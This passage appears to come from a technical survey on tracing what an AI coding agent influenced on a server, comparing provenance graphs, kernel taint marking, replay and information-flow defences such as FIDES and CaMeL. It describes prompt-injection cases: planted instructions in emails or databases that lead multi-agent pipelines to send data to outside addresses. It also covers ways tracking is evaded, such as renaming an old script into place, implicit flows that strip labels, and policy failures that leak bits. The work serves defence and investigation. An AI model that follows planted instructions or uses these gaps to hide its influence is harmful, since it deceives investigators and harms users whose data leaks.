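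The result is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9}. The search finds the nightly report but wrongly adds the database, because the graph can't show that the timestamp would have been the same anyway. The search doesn't mark the deploy token because the agent only read it.

The production configuration (object 7) is missing because the record ends at the network connection. King and Chen note that linking a message sent by one computer to its receipt by another requires both computers to cooperate. The result is therefore an upper bound only for objects on the server, and only if the recorder captured every event that could have carried influence.

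Using the permissions, without any log, gave nearly the same set, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9}. On a real server the two sets would differ much more. The job's account might be able to write to thousands of files, and the reachable set would include all of them, while the graph would include only those the job wrote to.

### Marking files inside the kernel

Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, runs a forward search while the agent works. It keeps a mark in the kernel for each process and file, and updates the marks by four rules.

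- **Process creation:** a child inherits its parent's mark. A process that loads a new program keeps its mark.
- **Write:** when a marked process successfully writes data to a file, the file gets a mark.
- **Read:** when an unmarked process successfully reads data from a marked file, the process gets a mark.
- **Exit:** when a marked child process ends, its parent gets a mark.

The exit rule deals with short-lived helper processes. If a monitoring script starts `cat` to read a marked file, `cat` gets the mark, but the script then uses the text. Without the exit rule, tracking could stop at `cat` and miss the script.

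Renaming a file doesn't spread marks. Agent-Warden stores the mark with the inode, so the file keeps its mark under the new name. The log records the rename as an edge.

Cui and colleagues write the update as an equation. Let τ(t) be a row of zeros and ones, with a one for each marked process or file. Let C(t) be a matrix for the event at step t, with a one in the row of the event's source and the column of its target, and zeros elsewhere. Then

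τ(t+1) = τ(t) OR (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)),

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition. The product has a one only if the source already had a mark, and the OR keeps all the old marks.

An example system has four nodes: the agent's shell, a build script, a nightly job and a report, in that order. At the start, only the shell is marked, so τ = (1, 0, 0, 0).

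| Event | The one in C | τ ⊗ C | New τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell writes to script | Row 1, column 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Job reads script | Row 2, column 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Job writes to report | Row 3, column 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

If the job reads the script and writes the report before the shell edits the script, the first two products are all zeros, and the result is (1, 1, 0, 0). So the equation accounts for the order of events without storing any times. For each event, Agent-Warden looks up the source's mark and, if necessary, sets the target's, without building these matrices.

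Cui and colleagues tested two ways of storing the marks. One is a table indexed by process number, whose entries need to be removed when processes end. The other attaches each mark to the kernel's record of the process or file, so the mark disappears with the record.

In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring script, which the agent hadn't started, used `cat` to read the renamed file and then wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records what an application reports about itself, recorded no link from the agent to that log. Agent-Warden reproduced the whole expected chain in 30 of 30 runs with each storage method on each of two machines, one AMD and one Arm.

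The slowdown test repeated a cycle of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. The average slowdown was 0.2% and 1.1% for the two methods on the AMD machine, and 3.5% for both on the Arm machine. The AMD figures are about as large as the variation between runs.

These results show that the rules work on one chain, which was chosen in advance. Cui and colleagues didn't measure how many unrelated processes and files get marked on a busy server, and the exit rule could mark many. When the nightly job in the example ends, the rule can pass its mark up to cron, and every job that cron starts afterwards inherits it. They acknowledge that the rule marks parents that never use their child's output, and that when the original parent has already exited, the mark may go to systemd, the program that starts most services on Linux.

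The rules can also miss real influence, because Agent-Warden doesn't follow memory-mapped files, io_uring, pipes, sockets or shared memory. If the nightly job sends its timestamp to a database server through a socket, Agent-Warden leaves out the database. That happens to be correct, but Agent-Warden would also leave out the database if the agent had sent it a harmful request.

Treating a rename as only a change of name leaves another gap. King and Chen describe an intruder who swaps the names of the current and backup password files so that programs use old passwords. An agent could similarly move an old script into the place of `build.sh`. The agent never wrote to the old script, so neither the script nor the job that runs it is marked. The rename is in the log, but someone has to look for it. Agent-Warden also has no rule for deletions, which raise the same problem because a program may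 behave differently when it can't find its settings.

Finally, the marks on files last only as long as the kernel keeps the inode in memory, so they disappear when the machine reboots or the kernel needs the memory for something else. In the test, the later read came tens of seconds after the agent had finished, but in the example, the mark on the build script would have to last 16 hours on a server that also runs large builds. If the kernel drops it during that time, the report never gets a mark. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the marks on disk in a later version, which would add some overhead. Until then, an investigator can instead search a saved log of all the machine's events, which doesn't depend on the marks.

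### Dependency explosion

A mark spreads easily and never goes away, so after a few hours a forward search may have marked most of the machine. A backward search may likewise lead to nearly everything that happened before. This growth is called dependency explosion.

Long-running processes are the main cause. Suppose a server handles 1,000 requests, and for each one it reads an input and then writes an output. If the requests are independent, there are 1,000 real links from an input to an output. But the time rule links each output to every input read before it, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 links. In the example, the database server would get a mark on Wednesday at 2:01, and everything it later sends to any client would appear to depend on the agent.

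Shared housekeeping files have a similar effect. On the systems King and Chen studied, the login program reads and writes a file that lists current sessions, so each login depends on all earlier ones. The command shell reads a history file when it starts and adds to it when it exits. If the agent had logged in normally on Monday morning, the session list would connect it to the other user's login that afternoon, and the set would then include object 10.

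King and Chen measured the problem on a machine they had set up for attackers to break into. One day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. A backward search from a modified login program reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still too many to examine by hand. Filtering left 24 objects and 28 events, which showed how the attacker had got in.

Hiding files that nobody wrote to during the period can't break a chain, because no event in the log could have affected them. The same is true of hiding helper programs that only take data from their parent and return a result. Riskier filters ignore the session list, or whole kinds of events that give an attacker little control, such as creating a file name in a shared directory. King and Chen warn that these filters may remove a vital link, and recommend them only where they remove a lot of noise at little risk.

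### Dividing long-running programs

If long-running processes cause the explosion, splitting them into smaller pieces should reduce it. Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, examined 94 long-running Linux programs, including web servers, databases, browsers and text editors. All of them had a main loop that waits for a request or a click, handles it, and waits for the next one. Their system, BEEP, splits a process at this loop, treating each pass as a separate unit with its own node in the graph.

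Units sometimes depend on one another. In the Firefox browser, for example, one unit may load a page and queue a request to save a file, and another unit saves the file later. BEEP also records when one unit leaves data in memory for another. It finds the loops and the relevant memory instructions by running each program on sample tasks, then modifies the program to log them. This doesn't require the source code.

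Lee and colleagues tested this on a user who visited 11 websites and read 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email contained a link to a malicious program, which the user downloaded and ran. A backward search from that program through ordinary logs gave a graph with 354 edges that led to Firefox, which had 225 connections, and then to the email program, which had read all the emails. BEEP's graph had 23 edges and led to the right website and email.

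Simpler methods didn't work. Choosing the connection closest in time to the saved file wrongly identified Google, because Firefox loads several pages at once and saves files with a delay. Splitting a process each time it reads from the network gave 145 edges but lost the connection to the email.

BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and added about 12% to the log. Its weakness is that if the sample runs never use a certain queue, BEEP doesn't record the links through it, and the graph may leave out something that depended on the attack. *MPI* calls correct and complete training highly challenging, and presents a system in which people instead mark the program's main tasks in its source code.

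Dividing the database server this way would prevent the explosion, because the agent's influence would reach the request that added Wednesday's timestamp but not every later request. The database would still be in the set, because that request came from the job that had read the changed script.

### A tool call as a unit

The harness also runs a loop, so each tool call and the processes it starts could form one unit. This works well for finding which call led to a particular write.

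But the units are far from independent. BEEP helps because a browser can usually load one page without using the contents of another, whereas a harness normally sends the model the earlier messages with each call, so something the agent read in its third call can affect its 200th. A run of 200 calls has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs in which the earlier call might have influenced the later one, and an upper bound has to include them all.

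This matters only when part of the run is suspect. If the investigator wants to know everything the agent affected, the search starts from the harness and includes every call anyway. But suppose the agent read a web page with planted instructions in call 120. Under the time rule, the page can't have influenced actions completed before then, so the company can keep that work. Every later call remains suspect, even if most had nothing to do with the page.

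Several recent systems use narrower links between calls. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links the output of one call to the input of a later one only if both contain the same web address, file path, file name, identifier or hash, and the match is unique. *GRADE* (2026), which separates the order of an agent's steps from their dependence on each other, similarly notes that ordinary tool traces can show that one step relied on another only where both touched the same named resource.

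Matches like these are useful evidence that information passed between two calls, but their absence proves little. If the agent reads a comment that some test is unreliable and then weakens the test, the two calls may have no text in common.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) handles missing links more cautiously. Its graph has a node for the user's prompt and one for each tool call, with an edge for every source of every argument. If Agent-Sentry can't identify where a value came from, it treats the value as if an attacker had supplied it. This is the right choice for an upper bound, but only if the recorded sources are complete. A model can combine everything in its context when it writes an argument, so a source that seems obvious may not be the only one.

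### Pruning the graph

Another way to handle dependency explosion is to keep only the edges that look important. *SPARSE* (Ying, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this in two steps, starting from an alert.

SPARSE's first step resembles Agent-Warden's marking, but the marks start at network connections. Any process that receives data from an address not on a trusted list is marked suspicious, and the mark spreads through reads, writes and new processes. SPARSE keeps only the events that carried the mark to the object of the alert. The second step scores each remaining path by how close together its events are in time and how similar they are in the amount of data. For example, if a process receives 526 bytes and immediately writes 526 bytes to a file, the two events are probably related. SPARSE then removes events that occur only on low-scoring paths.

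Ying and colleagues use the theft of data from a server as an illustration. The first step reduced about 200,000 edges to 27, and the second left 22. However, their statistics list only 20,807 edges for this attack, so the averages over all 15 test attacks are a better guide. The average fell from 227,589 edges to 417 after the first step and 113 after the second. About 13 edges per attack were actually part of it.

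SPARSE kept all of those, but it could easily miss some in other cases. It began to lose parts of the attacks when Ying and colleagues raised the score threshold. Three earlier systems, tested on the same data, lost an average of 0.7 to 5.7 of the roughly 13 important edges. After such pruning, the graph is no longer an upper bound. It is a good list of what to examine first, but an investigator can't rule out an object just because the pruning removed it.

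An agent's run also breaks some of SPARSE's assumptions. Ying and colleagues assume an outside attacker and exclude anyone with legitimate access to the machine. The harness receives the model's replies over the network, so SPARSE would treat everything the agent does after the first reply as suspicious. If an administrator put the model's address on the trusted list, SPARSE would treat none of the agent's work as suspicious until the agent read from another connection. SPARSE's scores also favour events that follow each other quickly, but the nightly job ran 16 hours after the agent's edit.

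Removing common activity has a similar drawback. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (Saito, 2025) identifies patterns that occur often in a small part of the log and deletes them from the graph, which reduced the search space by up to 52%. But a coding agent mostly runs the same editors, compilers and scripts as everyone else, so when it breaks something, the events may look routine and be deleted too.

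### Undoing an action and rerunning what followed

None of these searches can separate the nightly report from the database, because both have the same kind of path back to the agent. Telling them apart requires knowing what the job would have written if the script had stayed the same. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that finds this out by running the job again.

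Retro is a system designed to repair a computer after an attack without discarding legitimate users' work. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) gives the example of kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux kernel. In 2011, its administrators noticed a break-in 17 days after it happened. The site was offline for more than a month while they reinstalled every suspect server and restored old backups, losing all the data added since those backups were made.

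While the computer runs normally, Retro takes regular snapshots and logs every action with its inputs and outputs. Once an administrator has identified the action to undo, the repair works like this:

1. Retro restores the objects that the action changed to an earlier snapshot, and replaces the action in its history with one that does nothing.
2. It looks for later actions whose inputs may now be different.
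3. If an action's inputs are equivalent to the original ones, Retro skips it.
4. Otherwise, it restores the objects the action depends on, runs the action again with the corrected inputs, and checks what depended on the result.

The third step stops the effects from spreading further than necessary. Kim and colleagues describe an attacker, Eve, who adds an account for herself to the password file. An administrator then adds one for Alice, who logs in. Alice's login reads a file that Eve changed, so an ordinary graph search would include everything Alice does afterwards. But the login uses only Alice's entry, which is the same with or without Eve's, so Retro leaves Alice's session alone.

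In the example, Retro would restore the old build script and run Wednesday's job again. The new report would differ from the one on disk, which would confirm that the agent affected it. If the rerun used the original time, the job would send the database the same timestamp as before, so Retro would leave the database alone. This would remove the last false entry from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9}.

Kim and colleagues tried Retro on ten attacks. Retro handled six without help from the user. In two others, the user had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two the user had to redo some work by hand. Retro found all the effects in these tests and undid no legitimate changes. An earlier system, Taser, which follows marks without rerunning anything, wrongly reversed hundreds or thousands of files. When its users told it to ignore certain links, it missed parts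 of the attacks.

Retro made a website for submitting conference papers run 35% slower and produced 4 GB of logs a day. Continuously compiling the Linux kernel, which is closer to what a coding agent does, took 89% to 127% longer and produced 100 to 150 GB a day. Giving Retro its own processor core removed the slowdown for the website.

Retro also can't rerun everything. If an action contacted another computer, Retro may have to stop and prompt the administrator for a decision. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich extended the approach to several machines with an early prototype in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*. However, a company can rarely install such a system on a remote service it doesn't run.

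Retro also couldn't reliably rerun the agent itself. According to Kim, the approach works only where repeating an action gives the same result, and an agent may act differently the second time, as OpenClaw did. It is safer to undo everything the agent did from a certain point on and rerun only the ordinary programs that used its files.

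## Taint tracking inside programs and through language models

The forward search marked everything the nightly job wrote after reading the build script, whether or not the output used the script. Taint tracking is finer-grained because it follows the data inside the process. A taint is a label on data, and the tracker copies it to whatever a program computes from that data.

### Labels on bytes

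Dynamic taint analysis tracks labels on data while a program runs. The tracker keeps a table with an entry for every byte of the program's memory and every processor register. When the program reads an input of interest, the tracker labels the input's bytes. If an instruction copies a value, the copy gets the same label, and if it combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. A constant has no label, so overwriting a labelled value with a constant removes the label. When data leaves the program, for example in a write to a file, the tracker checks which labels the data has.

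Suppose that the nightly job, once it has run the build script, executes these five lines:

```
version = read_version("build.sh")
now = clock()
text = "Nightly build " + version
write(report, text)
insert(database, now)
```

The agent edited the build script, so the tracker gives all the text in that file the label A.

| Line | What happens | Labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The job copies the version string from the script | `version` has A |
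| 2 | The job reads the system clock | `now` has none |
| 3 | The job joins a constant and the version string | In `text`, only the version string has A |
| 4 | The job writes `text` to the report | The report has A |
| 5 | The job sends `now` to the database | The database has none |

The same process wrote to the nightly report and the database, but the tracker marks only the report as something the agent could have affected. If the investigator labels everything the agent's own processes wrote and tracks the labels through every other program on the server, the result is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8}. This is the whole changed set except the production configuration, which is on another machine.

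The result is partly luck, however. The report is in the set only because the job copies a version string from the script.

### Influence without copying

In an explicit flow, a program copies data into its output or computes the output from it. In an implicit flow, the data determines which instructions the program runs. Suppose the third line of the job were this instead:

```
if version == "2.1":
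    text = "Release build"
else:
    text = "Test build"
```

If the agent changes the version from 2.1 to 2.2, the report changes from "Release build" to "Test build". Both phrases are constants in the job's code, so neither has a label, and a tracker that follows only explicit flows marks the report as unaffected by the agent. Running a script also creates implicit flows, because the shell uses each line to decide which program to start. If the agent deletes a line that runs a test, the report may be shorter but contain no labelled bytes.

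An obvious repair is to label everything the program assigns inside a branch that a labelled value selected. This catches the change from "Release build" to "Test build", but it still misses some flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, discuss a classic counterexample, which works like this:

```
a = 1
b = 1
if fast: a = 0
if a: b = 0
```

Let `fast` be a setting, 0 or 1, that the agent put in the build script, so it has the label A.

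| `fast` | After the third line | After the fourth line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a` is 0, with label A | The program skips the assignment, so `b` is still 1, with no label |
| 0 | The program skips the assignment, so `a` is still 1, with no label | `b` is 0, with no label |

At the end, `b` always equals `fast` and never has a label. The tracker fails because it labels only the assignments the program executes, but a skipped assignment can also reveal information.

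A stricter tracker could label every variable that either branch might have set. It would have to analyse code that never ran, and its labels would spread much further. Suppose the job stops early if the build script fails. Whether the job reaches its last line then depends on the script, so the tracker has to label the timestamp too. This puts the database back into the set, which becomes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9}, the same as from the process graph.

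Following only explicit flows misses real effects, while following implicit flows as well includes things the agent didn't change. An explicit flow is good evidence that the agent's data reached an object, but the absence of one doesn't rule the object out.

### Tracking during a replay

Tracking every instruction slows a program considerably. Newsome and Song's TaintCheck, an early tracker for ordinary programs, made the compression program bzip2 run about 37 times slower in 2005. TaintDroid, which Enck and colleagues presented in 2010, tracked private data in Android phone apps and slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14%. Its slowdown was much smaller mainly because it worked inside Android's interpreter and labelled program variables instead of following each machine instruction. It also followed only explicit flows. Both figures are old, but more detailed tracking still means slower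 programs.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Rain*, postpone the detailed tracking until someone needs it. Their system, RAIN, works in three stages:

1. While the computer runs normally, RAIN logs system calls and saves the inputs it needs to repeat each program's execution exactly.
2. When an investigator asks about an object, RAIN searches the log for processes that could have a connection to it, and discards the rest.
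3. RAIN replays only the remaining processes, this time tracking labels through every instruction.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a program that reads files A, B and C and then sends data over the network. The system-call log connects the transmission to all three files, but a replay with labels can show that the data came from C alone.

In the example, the company would need to replay only Wednesday's job with labels on the build script, not 30 hours of work by the whole server. RAIN repeats the original run, while Retro would rerun the job with the old script. RAIN could therefore miss the report if the script had only affected which constant the job wrote, but Retro would detect that the text was different.

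A replay also doesn't follow data through the agent's model, which usually runs on another company's computers. RAIN would supply the model's recorded reply as a new input, with no connection to the text the harness sent. Ji and colleagues later worked on tracking data across several machines in *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking*, but a customer can't install a tracker on the model provider's servers. Continuing the labels past the model therefore requires a rule for which labels its reply should get.

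### Labels on a model's output

Even with access to the model, tracking taint through the instructions it executes wouldn't help much. A language model computes each word of its reply from all the text in its context, so the ordinary rule for combining values would give every word all the labels in the context.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore treat the model as a single step. If the context consists of messages with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the label on the reply is

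ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

where ⊔, called the join, combines labels. With the two labels "trusted" and "untrusted", one untrusted message makes the reply untrusted. A label can also list the people who might have written some data. If A, B or C could have written one message and B, C or D another, the join is the union, {A, B, C, D}. For secrecy, a label lists who may read the data, and the join is the intersection, {B, C}.

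This rule is safe but soon becomes uninformative, because a web page that stays in the context adds its label to every later action.

Costa and colleagues focus mainly on planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Their system, FIDES, checks labels before each tool call. Its policy can require, for example, that an agent transfer money only if the decision came from a trusted context. Under the simple label rule, one untrusted email would then block every later transfer.

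FIDES avoids much of this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions. Suppose the user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague:

1. The planning model requests the emails. FIDES stores their text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable.
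3. The planning model calls the tool that sends messages and gives it the colleague's name and the second variable. FIDES inserts the summary.

The planning model never reads the emails, so its context and its choice of tool and recipient stay trusted. The summary is untrusted, and an instruction planted in an email could still make it wrong.

Sometimes the planning model must know what a document contains before it can choose the next action. It can open the variable, which makes its context untrusted, or ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, and a policy may let a yes-or-no answer through because it carries only one bit.

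Like TaintDroid, FIDES covers only explicit flows, for which Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee. They point out that someone who sees which tools an agent calls may still learn something about the data that led to those calls, but they consider a guarantee that also covers implicit flows too restrictive to be practical.

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, some with planted instructions. With the policy checks on, no attack that violated the policies succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

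| Setting | No checks | Checks, with one label for the whole context | Checks, with FIDES's hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average, the simple rule cut the completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Travel is an exception because the policy allows many of the travel tools in an untrusted context, so the agent gains little from variables and sometimes handles them incorrectly. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

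Some of the lost tasks ought to fail under such a policy. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the labels are meant to prevent.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the labelled agents. In real use, many agents need a person's approval before each action with consequences, but the unprotected agent in a benchmark acts as if it had every approval. They therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without any approvals. Using o3-mini, an agent without labels completed 24.3%, an agent with one label for its whole context completed 35.5%, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

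Their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes the document's label to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

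### A program fixed in advance

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates decisions from data more strictly. A privileged model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program. If the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model, and the interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.

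*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpreter that attaches to every value a list of its sources and a list of the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these lists capabilities, though they are closer to taint labels than to the unforgeable references in Capsicum or seL4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments' capabilities and allows or refuses the call.

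Nikolaou and colleagues' example is a program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message.

| Step | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Read the channel | `messages` | An untrusted source |
| Have the quarantined model find Bob's address | `email` | A model that read an untrusted source |
| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address | None | The text is trusted, but the recipient isn't |

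Anyone who can post in the channel could have posted a false address, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the last step. CaMeL detects the violation when the program reaches that step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the program into a diagram of its possible states and checks every path before the program starts. It simplifies loops to keep the diagram finite, so it may reject some safe programs.

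Fixing the program in advance also helps an investigator work out what an agent could have changed. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. The investigator can therefore read the program and list every tool call that could have happened. The list is an upper bound, and making it doesn't require a log of the run. If the interpreter works correctly, the program in the example above can't have deleted a file, whatever was in the channel.

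How tight the bound is depends on the program. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could select any tool. A coding agent would have a similar problem, because it can't decide how to repair a build before it has seen the errors. If its program passes a command from the quarantined model to a shell, the bound includes everything the shell can reach.

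CaMeL also makes agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four specialised agents. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, though 13 points is still a lot.

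Those tests didn't use any policies on data. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed 66.7% of the tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Both figures are rough because there are only 16 tasks, which they ran three times each.

### Where the labels get lost

CaMeL also has the flaw shown in the example with `fast`. Garby and colleagues show that its interpreter labels a variable only in the branch that the program takes, so a program can copy a secret into an unlabelled variable. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into text removed the value's label. CaMeL doesn't track labels in the loop that retries a failed program, so whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

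Their alternative is a small programming language, LLMbda, with a machine-checked proof that also covers implicit flows. The proof does not rule out a program revealing information by failing to finish. An agent written in LLMbda completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL without its policies, given the uncertainty. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both involved a task in which the agent had to make whatever payment a file specified, and the agent had endorsed the file's contents.

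Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. One agent read the database, a main agent had the data summarised, and a third sent the message. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The summary was untrusted data for the main agent, but the main agent included it in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and wrote a program that sent the email to the outside address.

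Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the 112 delegated tasks, the extension lowered the score by a further 3.2 points on average.

An investigator who relies on labels to rule something out should check every place where data leaves the tracked part of the system and comes back, because a value that has lost its label looks the same as one that never had a connection to the agent.

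### Estimating influence from a log

FIDES and CaMeL have to be in place before the agent starts. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues present in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), works from a log after the run. It looks for influence from chosen sources, such as web pages, on chosen actions, such as sending an email. It estimates which sources affected a model's reply instead of assuming that everything in the context did.

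NeuroTaint begins by comparing the text of each source with the text of the action, from the most exact test to the least:

1. When a source arrives, NeuroTaint adds a unique marker to its text where possible. If the marker appears in the action, the text came from that source.
2. It looks for a sequence of text that both have in common, and reports a match if the sequence is at least 15% as long as the shorter text.
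3. It converts both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and reports a match if the similarity is at least 0.60. This can find a source that the model has paraphrased.
4. It divides a long source into pieces and compares each one, because a single relevant paragraph may have little effect on the embedding of a whole page.

These tests can't find implicit flows, such as when a web page leads an agent to call a different tool but none of the page's text appears in the call. If the text comparison finds nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source in the agent's history with neutral text, such as a message that the search found no relevant information. It then asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call, and reports an influence if the answer is no. This resembles Retro's rerun, except that a model predicts what the agent would have done.

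NeuroTaint also saves labels alongside anything the agent stores in its long-term memory. When the agent retrieves a note days later, the labels return with it, so NeuroTaint can connect an action in the new session to a document from the old one.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, a source was meant to influence the action.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
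|---|---|---|
| Influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of influences found) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (a combined score) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint's advantage was greatest where influence passed through memory or between agents. It found 28 of those 30 cases, and FIDES found five.

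However, Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, around the three kinds of influence that NeuroTaint was designed to find. FIDES is meant to block forbidden actions, not to reconstruct what influenced them. It also raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Those 40 misses may be due more to how FIDES was connected to the frameworks than to its method. NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same on two existing benchmarks that measure whether an agent did something unsafe.

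The false alarms are a bigger concern for a coding agent. The benchmark includes 14 scenarios in which the source and the action share a topic but the source did not influence the action, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. When an agent spends 30 hours repairing a build, most of what it reads and writes is about that build.

The results also depend on which model runs the agent. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, but with Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, partly because the stronger model sometimes ignored the planted text. The benchmark still counted those cases as influences NeuroTaint should have found.

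Even at its best, NeuroTaint missed 13 of 200 influences, so its output isn't an upper bound and an investigator can't use it to rule an influence out. It also raises false alarms, so the influences it reports aren't a sound lower bound either. It could still help an investigator decide what to examine first, and it adds only about a quarter of a second of analysis per step.

### From the agent's inputs to its outputs

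FIDES, CaMeL and NeuroTaint all track which inputs influenced an agent. Finding out what an agent could have touched requires tracking what its outputs influenced, so the labels have to start at the agent's actions and follow their effects through files, databases and other programs.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues describe each tool by the stored data it may read and the stored data it may write. After a call, everything the tool may have written gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and everything the tool may have read. If labels list possible writers and each agent run counts as a writer, the label on a piece of data lists every run that could have contributed to it through explicit flows.

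This works well for a tool with a narrow purpose, such as one that adds events to a calendar. A shell can write to anything its account can change, so one shell command would put the agent's label on all of it, and the result would be no better than the reachable set. For a shell, the labels need to come from a kernel record of what each command actually wrote.

NeuroTaint's practice of storing labels with an agent's memory is useful here too. If a second agent reads the first agent's notes file a week later, the first agent's label should enter the second agent's context and then cover everything it does. Hidden variables could limit the spread, because if the second agent passes the notes on in a variable without reading them, their contents don't affect which actions it chooses later.

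*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports an agent's decision from anything that influenced it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Someone listing the damage needs to include such influences, so a record of the sources the agent cited isn't enough.

The ways these systems remove labels are unsuitable for an investigation. When a user endorses an email in Prudentia, the agent may act on it freely, but its actions still depend on the email's contents, so an investigator needs the original label as well as the new one. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer through because one bit is too little to contain a planted instruction, but one bit is enough to determine whether an agent deletes a directory.

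## Cost and precision over long runs

Most tests of these methods are short. Cui and colleagues measured the slowdown from their kernel marks on a workload that took 1.57 seconds on one machine and 8.30 seconds on the other. The example's run is about 13,000 times as long as the slower run. Over that length of time, a method's records can become too large to keep or search, and its answer can grow to include nearly everything on the server.

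### How long agents now run

In each of the break-ins that Anthropic reported, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours. Teams can work for longer. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two projects that produced computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the first, dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code. According to Anthropic's technical note on that project, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the agents ran largely on their own. In the second, 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, which is up to 28,700 hours of agent time, or more than three years.

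Investigations may also start late. One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it more than six months later. A log kept for only 30 days would have been gone by then.

### How much a recorder has to store

Suppose the server in the example produces 1,000 events a second and each record takes 200 bytes. Thirty hours is 108,000 seconds, so the log takes

1,000 × 200 × 108,000 bytes = 21.6 GB.

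Busy machines can produce much more log data. *DEHYDRATOR* (Ying, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used seven sets of system logs, most of them from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The sets averaged 39 GB over 6.7 hours, which would come to about 175 GB over 30 hours. Together they have over a billion entries, or roughly 6,000 a second at 270 bytes each. The assumed record size of 200 bytes is therefore realistic, but the assumed rate of 1,000 events a second is low for machines like these.

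The format of the records affects the log's size as much as the number of events does. The log in the example would take 92 GB with Linux Audit's average of 850 bytes, but 1.8 GB with eAudit's 17 bytes.

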